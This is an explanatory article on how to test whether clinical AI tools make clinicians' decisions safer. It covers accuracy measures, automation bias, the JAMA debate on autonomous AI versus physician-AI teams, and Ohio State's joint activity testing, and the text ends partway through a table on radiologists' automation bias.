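# How to test whether clinical AI makes clinicians' decisions safer

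## What clinical AI does to a decision, and the basic measures

A clinical AI tool is software that gives a clinician a finding, a risk score, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a patient. In most current uses, a doctor or nurse reads the output, weighs it against what else they know about the patient, and makes the decision. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a shift from decision-maker to AI reviewer, in which clinicians accept, reject or revise a machine's diagnosis instead of working one out from scratch.

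In a routine example from *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she follows the flag and it is wrong, the patient gets unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify skipping the biopsy, and the patient is harmed if the tool was right. The tool affects the patient through her decision, so a patient can end up worse off with an accurate tool or better off with a flawed one. Researchers therefore disagree about what a safety test should measure.

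### Three kinds of tool

Image readers are AI tools that mark or sort medical images. The best-tested example comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, reports that the software reduced reading work by 44%.

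Risk scores and alerts appear without clinicians requesting them. The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a common electronic records system, estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and updates the estimate in the patient's record every 20 minutes, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model before anyone had tested it independently.

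A clinician who consults a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, describes the case in ordinary words and gets a written reply. Goh and colleagues randomised 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4, a model from 2023. Sánchez reports that the median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, and nobody knows quite why physicians with access to it scored lower. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians prompted it poorly and dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression, but they did not test either explanation.

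### Accuracy, trust and reliance

All of these percentages depend on a reference standard, which is the best available answer that researchers can score a decision against. It may be a biopsy result for a lump or the judgment of an expert panel for a written case. A reference standard is harder to get in breast screening because women whose mammograms look clear don't have biopsies, so researchers have to wait and count the cancers later found among them.

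With a reference standard in hand they can work out two rates:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{sick patients flagged}}{\text{all sick patients}}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{\text{healthy patients cleared}}{\text{all healthy patients}}$$

In MASAI, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is therefore 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Without AI, these rates were 5.0 and 1.76, which gives a sensitivity of about 74% (the trial's figure, from unrounded counts, is 73.8%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

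A difference in total cancers between the groups complicates that calculation. The AI group had 7.95 per 1,000 women and the other group 6.76, although random assignment should have made the groups alike. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers may also be tumours that would otherwise have been found after the follow-up ended, or never. Detecting one of these raises the measured sensitivity as much as detecting a cancer whose early discovery saves a life.

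Accuracy, the share of all cases a reader gets right, is a poor substitute for these two rates when a disease is rare. If about 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, a reader who called every mammogram clear would be right more than 99% of the time but would never find a cancer.

In an outside check across 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez cites, the sepsis model had poor sensitivity (33%) and fairly weak specificity (83%), and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply about 66 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays (a calculation, not a count from the study). The model flags 22 of the 66 and misses 44. It also flags 159 of the 934 stays without sepsis, so a nurse who answers all 181 alerts finds sepsis 22 times.

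Researchers can compute the same rates for a tool, for a clinician, or for the clinician-AI pair, which is judged by the clinician's final decision. They need other terms to describe how the clinician responds to the tool. Trust is how dependable the clinician believes the tool to be, and reliance is how far the clinician's decision follows it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's actual reliability on the case at hand.

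Clinicians' reported trust in an AI recommendation can differ from their reliance on it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses as participants, people reported lower average trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. A questionnaire alone would have missed this difference. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), found that 57 measured trust, and 41 of those used self-report.

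Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and give too little weight to evidence against it. A tool's silence may also mislead clinicians. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians take a missing alert as reassurance. They distinguish this from automation bias because there is no recommendation on the screen to question. They support the idea with a thought experiment, not data. In it, a chest X-ray tool that catches 95% of lung nodules misses one and returns "no findings". The radiologist then looks less hard and misses it too, and the record shows an ordinary human miss with no trace of the AI. It seems sensible to count both incorrect recommendations and missed alerts as wrong-advice cases, meaning those where the tool's output is incorrect.

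Complementarity means that the clinician and the tool err on different cases, so together they could, but won't necessarily, do better than either alone. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, which Strong and colleagues cite, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is uncommon.

### Four kinds of study

The easiest way to test a tool is to run it without clinicians on stored cases whose answers are already known. This takes up no clinician's time, so researchers can use a great many cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. Both sensitivities are far lower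 than MASAI's, but longer follow-up counts more late-appearing cancers as misses, and the human figure here is for one reader rather than two. This kind of test shows how often the tool errs and on what sort of case, but not what a radiologist would have done with the output.

Reader studies and vignette studies test clinicians on cases shown on a screen or on paper, without live patients. Clinicians interpret images in reader studies and judge written patient cases in vignette studies. Often the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without the tool, with a gap between rounds so that their memory of the cases fades. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 42 of them had several readers or had the same clinicians work both with and without AI.

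In these studies the experimenter can also control the tool's output. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, and because physicians were assigned to the groups at random, the errors are the likely cause. The trial doesn't show how much harm such errors do in practice, because half the cases contained a planted error, a far higher rate than anyone would accept in a real tool, and the physicians weren't treating real patients.

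Simulation restores some of the working conditions that vignettes leave out. Morey, Rayo and Woods, who study human-machine systems at Ohio State University, came close to this in a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* describes the setup as a remote patient-monitoring scenario. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. Participants did so with no AI help, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with highlighted vital signs, or with both aids. Arguably, these were still vignettes presented on a better screen. A fuller simulation would add interruptions, colleagues and several patients getting worse at once. Researchers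 could then watch whether people notice a tool's error and recover from it, which a single rating cannot capture.

In a trial in care, researchers assign real patients to be treated with or without the tool and follow what happens to them. This gives the most direct evidence on whether patients do better, but it is slow. The MASAI trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and its main result was published in 2026. The method also doesn't easily separate the effects of different changes. MASAI compared two whole ways of running a screening service, and the one that used the software also had fewer second readings, so the trial's headline rates provide little evidence of how a radiologist reacts to a wrong mark from the software.

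### One test of 200 cases

Suppose clinicians make a yes-or-no decision on each of 200 cases, without the tool and then with it, and a reference standard settles who was right. The case numbers are invented. Before the clinicians see the tool's answers, the results look like this:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Clinician wrong | 42 | 8 | 50 |
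| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The 8 cases that both get wrong are shared misses. The clinicians then see the tool's answers. The two already agree on the 138 and the 8, so assume that nobody changes their mind on those cases. That leaves 54 disagreements. In the 42 cases where only the tool is right, clinicians switch to its answer in 30. In the 12 where only the clinician is right, they keep their answer in 5 and switch to the tool's wrong answer in 7. The aided total is 138 + 30 + 5 = 173 correct decisions.

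| Cases | Clinician unaided | Clinician aided | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 150 (75%) | 173 (86.5%) | 180 (90%) |
| The 180 where the tool is right | 138 (76.7%) | 168 (93.3%) | 180 (100%) |
| The 20 where the tool is wrong | 12 (60%) | 5 (25%) | 0 (0%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 11.5 percentage points because the AI's advice corrects 30 decisions and spoils 7. On the cases where the advice is wrong, accuracy falls by 35 points. A clinician who always chose the right answer when they and the AI disagreed would get 138 + 42 + 12 = 192 cases right, or 96%.

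People who would test the tool alone care about the 90%. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, argues that AI by itself is likely to do better at cognitive medical tasks than physicians do, with or without AI help. Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, co-wrote it, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The invented numbers give this view some support, because the clinicians caught 5 of the tool's errors but rejected 12 of its correct answers, so they got 7 fewer cases right than the tool did alone.

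Morey, Rayo and Woods would test clinicians on cases the tool gets wrong, because they think average gains can hide rare but severe failures. The figure that worries them is the fall from 60% to 25%, which no one could infer from the 86.5%.

*Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises a 2026 editorial by Rodman and Zwaan, who would treat the tool as a fallible second opinion and ask whether clinicians decide better with it than without it. They would compare 75% without the tool to 86.5% with it. The 96% shows how much room for improvement remains, because clinician and tool share so few errors.

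*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the tool inside real clinical work, and gives reasons to doubt the 30 and the 5 used to calculate the aided figure. Both counts rest on the assumption that a clinician either accepts or rejects the advice. But a tool that misleads a doctor about a diagnosis might also prompt a further test that helps the patient. And if the alert appears only after the doctor has entered the order, and nobody goes back to change it, accuracy stays at 75% however good the tool is.

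## The case for testing the AI alone

If clinicians reject more of an AI tool's correct answers than its wrong ones, their supervision makes decisions worse, and a safety test should first measure the tool's own accuracy. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made this case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026). They were arguing against the American Medical Association (AMA), which holds that AI should assist physicians, and against Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Wachter expects physicians who use AI to provide the best care, and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class".

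### The argument in JAMA

A review of studies published since January 2024 that compared AI with physicians concluded that large language models rival or outperform licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. It predicts that the gap will grow, because the models keep improving while physicians who depend on them may lose skill, as some endoscopists seem to have done after working with AI.

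Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) presents the argument that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats the two working together, so a physician who stays in the loop to correct the AI will add more errors than they remove. Part of the reason given is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. The article cites evidence of this aversion in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, with the strongest effect among highly trained experts.

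They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures stay with clinicians. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) notes that radiology is also an exception, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion column, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and that Baker-Butler is his research assistant. The column also complains that JAMA's press release called the essay a "peer-reviewed study" when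 it is an opinion piece. The authors' interests are a good reason to check which studies they relied on and which they set aside, though having an interest doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

### When overriding the AI does harm

In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel offered the intuition that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be making a mistake than fixing one.

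A little algebra shows when this holds. Suppose the decision is yes or no, so that overturning a right answer always produces a wrong one. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the clinician corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the clinician spoils. Then

$$\text{accuracy of the pair}=a+(1-a)\,c-a\,s$$

and the pair beats the tool alone only if

$$\frac{c}{s}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

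In the invented test of 200 cases, clinicians corrected 25% of the tool's errors (5 of 20) and wrongly changed 6.7% of its right answers (12 of 180). They were therefore 3.75 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. With a 90% accurate tool, that ratio has to exceed 9 for clinicians to remove more errors than they add. With a 99.9% accurate tool, it has to exceed 999, which no human reviewer is likely to manage.

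Clinicians can fail this test by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion), which raises *s*, or by accepting bad advice (automation bias), which lowers *c*. The legal scholar Price worries about automation bias and argues that rushed clinicians have little opportunity for careful oversight anyway, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of his work, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

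The formula's one large gap is that it counts every error the same. Suppose the 5 errors that clinicians caught were missed heart attacks, and the 12 correct answers they changed to wrong ones led only to an unnecessary blood test. Clinicians using the tool would then be safer than the tool alone, despite their lower accuracy.

### What happened when researchers compared all three

The JAMA article's claim about teams relies heavily on one meta-analysis. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the combination. To pool results scored on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of −0.23 means the combination's average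 score was lower by about a quarter of that spread.

| Comparison | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where humans were better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |

AI improved people's performance on average, but when the AI was better than the people, adding them didn't improve its performance. The last row is an easy standard to meet. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, if the AI is more accurate, a person can improve simply by always following its recommendation, and then it is unclear why the person is there.

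One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis, which fits both results, is that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

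It is harder to say how much of this carries over to medicine. Medical Economics puts the number of medical experiments at 20 or more, and many of the others tested students or online crowdworkers. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the average is a weak guide to any particular tool. And the JAMA authors treat old evidence inconsistently. epocrates reports that they dismissed an 83-study meta-analysis, which showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet the 106 experiments all came out before July 2023. The authors could fairly reply that the meta-analysis of those experiments is about how people treat advice, which may change more slowly than the models do.

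The authors' other main support is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues. As Medical Economics quotes it, physician-AI teams did not outperform medical AI alone. The argument needs a stronger finding, that the teams did worse than the AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found only that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, and they called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

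Individual trials show how much the loss can vary. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, lists three that report all the scores needed:

| Trial and task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024: diagnostic reasoning, 50 physicians, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025: management reasoning, 92 physicians, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
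| McDuff and colleagues, 2025: right diagnosis among ten listed, 20 physicians, a fine-tuned PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The first trial, which is the famous one, reported that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources (subtracting the medians gives 18). It did a great deal to spread the idea that doctors make the AI perform worse, but it used only six cases and a model that is now old, so it is mainly of historical interest. The same group's follow-up trial, with more physicians and a different task, had a result that the first gave no reason to expect: physicians with GPT-4 scored within a point of GPT-4 alone.

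### Brodeur and newer models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, have widened the gap between AI and unaided physicians. Brodeur and colleagues, writing in Science in 2026, ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 and compared it with more than 100 physicians. The model scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians. It scored 89% on management reasoning, which means deciding what to do next, compared with 34% for physicians.

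Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes the researchers' most realistic experiment, which used 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. They gave the model the notes from triage, the first assessment on arrival. It reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 51 cases (67%), while two attending doctors did so in 42 (55%) and 38 (50%).

These are good results for the AI, but Brodeur and colleagues tested the model by itself, so the emergency experiment can't show what a doctor working with o1 would have done. At 67% accuracy, the formula requires the ratio of *c* to *s* to exceed only about 2, so a doctor who was a little more than twice as likely to overturn the model's wrong answers as its right ones would have improved on it. Emanuel's argument gets stronger as accuracy approaches 100%, and o1 was far from that on this task. OpenAI has since replaced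 o1, and newer models may well do better.

### How to build such a test

A fair comparison of AI with physicians needs cases with a reference standard, and the AI and the physicians have to get the same information. The second condition is easy to break. In one study that the JAMA paper cites, Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right answer about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, compared with 15.9% for physicians, who saw only 302 of those cases.

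Graders then score the answers without knowing who wrote them, since a grader who expects the AI to win, or wants it to lose, may mark accordingly. Graders may still recognise the AI by its style. Brodeur and colleagues checked this by asking two doctors to identify which lists of diagnoses came from the AI. The doctors got 15% and 3% right. Random guessing would give about 50%, so presumably they declined to guess most of the time.

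The researchers also have to decide beforehand what result would count as success. If the question is whether a hospital can safely remove the clinician from a decision, the AI doesn't have to be better. It has to be not much worse, and "not much" needs a number. This number is the non-inferiority margin, written δ. The AI passes if

$$\text{lower end of the 95\% interval for }(p_{\text{AI}}-p_{\text{comparator}})>-\delta$$

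where each *p* is the share of cases decided correctly.

Suppose an AI and a group of clinicians judge the same 400 cases. The AI gets 340 right (85%) and the clinicians 344 (86%). Only the AI is right on 28 cases, and only the clinicians are right on 32. The difference is −1 percentage point. Its standard error comes from the cases where they differ:

$$\frac{\sqrt{28+32-(28-32)^2/400}}{400}\approx 1.9\text{ points}$$

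The 95% interval runs from about −4.8 to +2.8, so the AI passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 3. A 5-point margin means accepting up to 50 extra wrong decisions per 1,000 patients, which might be tolerable for dry skin but surely not for chest pain.

To justify removing the clinician from the loop, a study must show that AI alone performs at least as well as clinicians using AI, since those are the clinicians it would replace. The JAMA argument depends on this comparison, which a study of AI against unaided doctors doesn't make.

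Severe errors need their own limit. In NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 real requests by primary care doctors for specialist advice, 31 language models gave recommendations with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that the models' safety scores correlated only moderately with their scores on existing medical knowledge tests. Rare errors also take many cases to rule out. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool errs less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without an error, so a test on 76 or 377 cases is far too small to establish Emanuel's 99.9%.

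### Who supplied the facts?

Wachter accepts much of the JAMA argument. In a passage that Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote in their reply, he agrees that AI will often outperform humans "given a curated set of facts" and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he objects to the curating. Before the AI is given a case, a clinician has usually questioned the patient, noticed what matters and left out the rest. A test that starts from a tidy case history gives the AI credit for the clinician's work.

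Wachter's evidence was an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople prompted it than when it received written clinical cases. Wachter (2026) published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They say the laypeople were describing somebody else's illness, so a patient's "worst headache of their life" could reach the AI as a bad headache. They argue that a real patient would have described it accurately. They are right about the flaw in the design, but the study can't show that real patients would have done better.

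Proponents of testing the AI alone also cite tests in which AI gathered the facts itself. Google's AMIE, a conversational system, questioned actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Expert physicians rated it favourably on drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for primary care physicians. However, the primary care physicians had to use an unfamiliar text chat, which probably lowered their ratings.

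The best example from those who favour testing the AI alone involved 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment, and then a physician saw the patient with the AI's recommendation available. Graders rated the physicians' own recommendations worse than the AI's. This evidence is relevant because the patients were real and the AI collected the information. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, criticising what appears to be the same study, points out that it covered simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, in a virtual urgent care clinic, and that the graders were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. Someone still had to treat those patients, so the study supports letting AI handle some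 visits alone more than it supports taking physicians out of the clinic.

### Does bad teamwork have to stay bad?

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision. Only three experiments instead divided the task in advance, assigning some parts to the human and others to the AI. Their average result was slightly positive (*g* = 0.22) but too uncertain to conclude much from. Vaccaro and colleagues say they don't regard combining humans and AI as a bad idea, but they think researchers need to find better ways to do it.

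The participants may also have had too little practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which revisits the same meta-analysis, argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was worth following. A doctor who uses one tool for a year and finds out which of its calls were wrong might do better, or might stop checking its output. How people and AI work together seems to matter in clinical studies too. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that in the 52-study review, clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. Trials of other designs have begun, including the one in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025).

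The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the JAMA paper. Showing a doctor the AI's answer and letting the doctor overrule it often loses some of the AI's accuracy, but this doesn't mean that every arrangement involving a doctor will.

### Better decisions and healthier patients

The physician Sumant Ranji objects to what the studies measure. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he says decades of quality improvement in hospitals have shown that doing better on a measurable process, such as following a guideline, doesn't always mean better care. Most of the evidence in the JAMA paper concerns processes, and much of it comes from simulated patients. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model that supported clinicians' decisions improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to treatment failure, the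 trial's main outcome.

This is a strong objection to treating a high score as proof of safety, but a weaker one to the JAMA argument, because the Kenyan clinics used AI to assist clinicians, the arrangement that article predicts will disappoint. Ranji's point applies to both sides, since neither AI alone nor clinicians using AI warrant much confidence until someone measures what happens to patients. Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real care, and blames the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment for holding back trials there.

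The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that many of the studies were unblinded simulations, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. He also wrote that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of tasks." The AMA's framework gives physicians the job of weighing competing risks and fitting a decision to the patient's circumstances and goals. Those are real parts of care that a score for correct diagnoses leaves out. But a physician can talk through a patient's goals without having the power to overrule an AI's diagnosis, so Whyte's point doesn't settle who should make the diagnosis.

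### A licence for AI

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about the doctor's future role, but in May 2026 they and Bergman proposed licensing clinical AI. Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues had already made a similar proposal in JAMA Internal Medicine. As Awesome Capital (2026) describes it, an AI would follow a path like a doctor's, with rigorous training before release and supervision while in use. Axios reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has floated a related idea in a discussion paper, which is to assess medical devices that use generative AI much as physicians are assessed.

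Tests of the AI alone can serve the purpose that licensing exams serve for doctors. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) likens the reasoning studies to physicians' licensing and board examinations, which isolate difficult reasoning without reflecting the breadth of practice. New doctors who pass their exams still work under supervision, and an AI could do the same. Its supervisor could review a sample of its decisions afterwards and compare them with how the patients fared. This would replace approving each decision as it was made, the step where the JAMA paper predicts harm.

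## The case for testing clinicians on the AI's mistakes

An AI that passes a licensing exam will still make mistakes, and with most of today's tools a clinician sees the AI's answer before deciding. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods argue that a safety test has to show what clinicians do when that answer is wrong. If a nurse would have got a case right without the AI but gets it wrong after seeing its answer, the tool has done harm that testing the AI alone could not reveal.

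AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical night shift on a surgical ward. A dashboard rates one patient as low risk, so the nurse attends to others. Minutes later the patient's oxygen level plunges. The nurse stabilises the patient, then finds that the algorithm had missed a heart rate that had been slowly rising for hours.

### Why they distrust averages

Morey, Rayo and Woods object to evaluations that reduce a tool's effect to one number, such as average performance. In the invented test of 200 cases, accuracy with the tool rose by 11.5 points overall but fell by 35 points on the cases the tool got wrong. The fall had little effect on the average because the tool gave wrong advice in only 20 cases. With a 99% accurate tool, only 2 of the 200 cases would have wrong advice. Even if clinicians got both right without the tool and both wrong with it, this would lower the average by only one point.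 As a tool becomes more accurate, the average therefore shows less of how its remaining errors affect clinicians.

A plain average also gives a missed heart attack the same weight as an unnecessary blood test. Worries about averages are older than current AI. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) warned that computer aids can make some decisions worse in ways that common methods of assessment may miss. They reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, earlier software that marked suspicious areas on the images.

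A hospital has to add up the good and the harm to decide whether to switch a tool on for everybody, so it is reasonable to want an average. The hospital can calculate one from the separate results, weighting each by how common and how serious it is. If a study reports only the average, the hospital can't recover the separate results.

### How joint activity testing works

Rayo's laboratory developed joint activity testing in 2020. The method measures people and AI together on challenging cases in which the AI does well, middling and badly. By October 2021 the laboratory had used it in four domains, according to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing* (CSEL is the Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab). In outline, a tester would:

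1. Choose past cases with known outcomes, ranging from easy to hard.
2. Run the AI on them and group the cases by how good its output is. If the AI predicts emergencies, a 90% risk for a patient who went on to have one is strong output, 50% is middling and 10% is poor.
3. Ask clinicians to judge the cases with the AI and without it.
4. Compare their performance with and without the AI separately for strong, middling and poor output.

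The tester has to deliberately include cases the AI gets wrong. If a tool is right 90% of the time, about a third of random samples of ten cases will contain no errors (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a test on one of those samples could not measure how clinicians handle a mistake.

The tester can also plot performance against difficulty on what Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls a joint performance graph. A steep drop on this graph is a sign of brittleness, meaning that the clinician and AI together perform adequately up to some level of difficulty and then do much worse. In *JAT*, Morey and Rayo hope to extrapolate from such results to situations that nobody tested. This is ambitious, because a test of ten cases gives only a few points on the graph, and a case can be hard for reasons that the chosen measure of difficulty leaves out.

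### The 2025 nursing study

Morey, Rayo and Woods published the method's largest trial so far, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. The display for each of the ten intensive-care cases showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results. The AI added a predicted risk of an emergency, annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or nothing.

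Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale of 1 to 10, according to AI Frontiers, or 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Good performance meant rating concern high for patients who later had an emergency and low for those who didn't.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

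A fall of more than 100% sounds impossible, but these percentages describe a gap between two ratings, and a gap can go below zero. A simple version of the calculation is

$$\text{change}=\frac{G_{\text{AI}}-G_{0}}{G_{0}}\times 100\%$$

where *G* is the average concern for emergency patients minus the average concern for the others. *G*₀ is the gap without AI and *G*<sub>AI</sub> the gap with it.

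Suppose that without AI, participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3. If good predictions move those averages to 7.8 and 3.0, the gap grows to 4.8, which is 60% better. If misleading predictions move both averages to 5.5, the gap is zero and performance is 100% worse, because participants no longer tell emergencies from non-emergencies. If the averages become 5.2 for emergencies and 5.8 for the others, the gap is −0.6, which is 120% worse, and participants are more worried about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies.

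So the published result means that, with the most misleading predictions, participants either lost nearly all of their ability to tell the two groups apart or ranked them in the wrong order. It doesn't mean that they made 120% more wrong decisions, because they only rated their concern and took no action. A real nurse whose concern was 5 out of 10 might well have gone to look at the patient.

The same invented scale shows why the researchers want each band reported separately. Suppose a tool's predictions are strong for 80% of patients, middling for 15% and poor for 5%:

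| AI's predictions | Share of patients | Gap without AI | Gap with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | +60% |
| Middling | 15% | 3.0 | 3.3 | +10% |
| Poor | 5% | 3.0 | −0.3 | −110% |
| All | 100% | 3.0 | 4.3 | +44% |

A hospital that saw only the bottom row would probably buy the tool.

In the study, neither the participants nor the algorithm did better on every case, and the algorithm did poorly on some cases that people without AI found easy. When participants saw misleading predictions on those easy cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Anyone who had tested the two separately would have expected them to make up for each other's mistakes.

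Morey, Rayo and Woods found that participants didn't reliably recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong. They conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patient, and that neither laziness nor a conscious choice to leave the decision to the AI explains the results. The first conclusion seems plausible, but the second is harder to accept on this evidence, because someone who had stopped checking the predictions would also fail to tell good ones from bad ones.

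The annotations alone had effects similar to those of the predictions, but weaker. Adding them to the predictions didn't significantly change the results, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" any effect of the annotations. Developers often propose explanations to help clinicians catch an AI's errors, and this study is a good reason to test whether they do before relying on them.

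### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

An earlier experiment found a similar effect in practising specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

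| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
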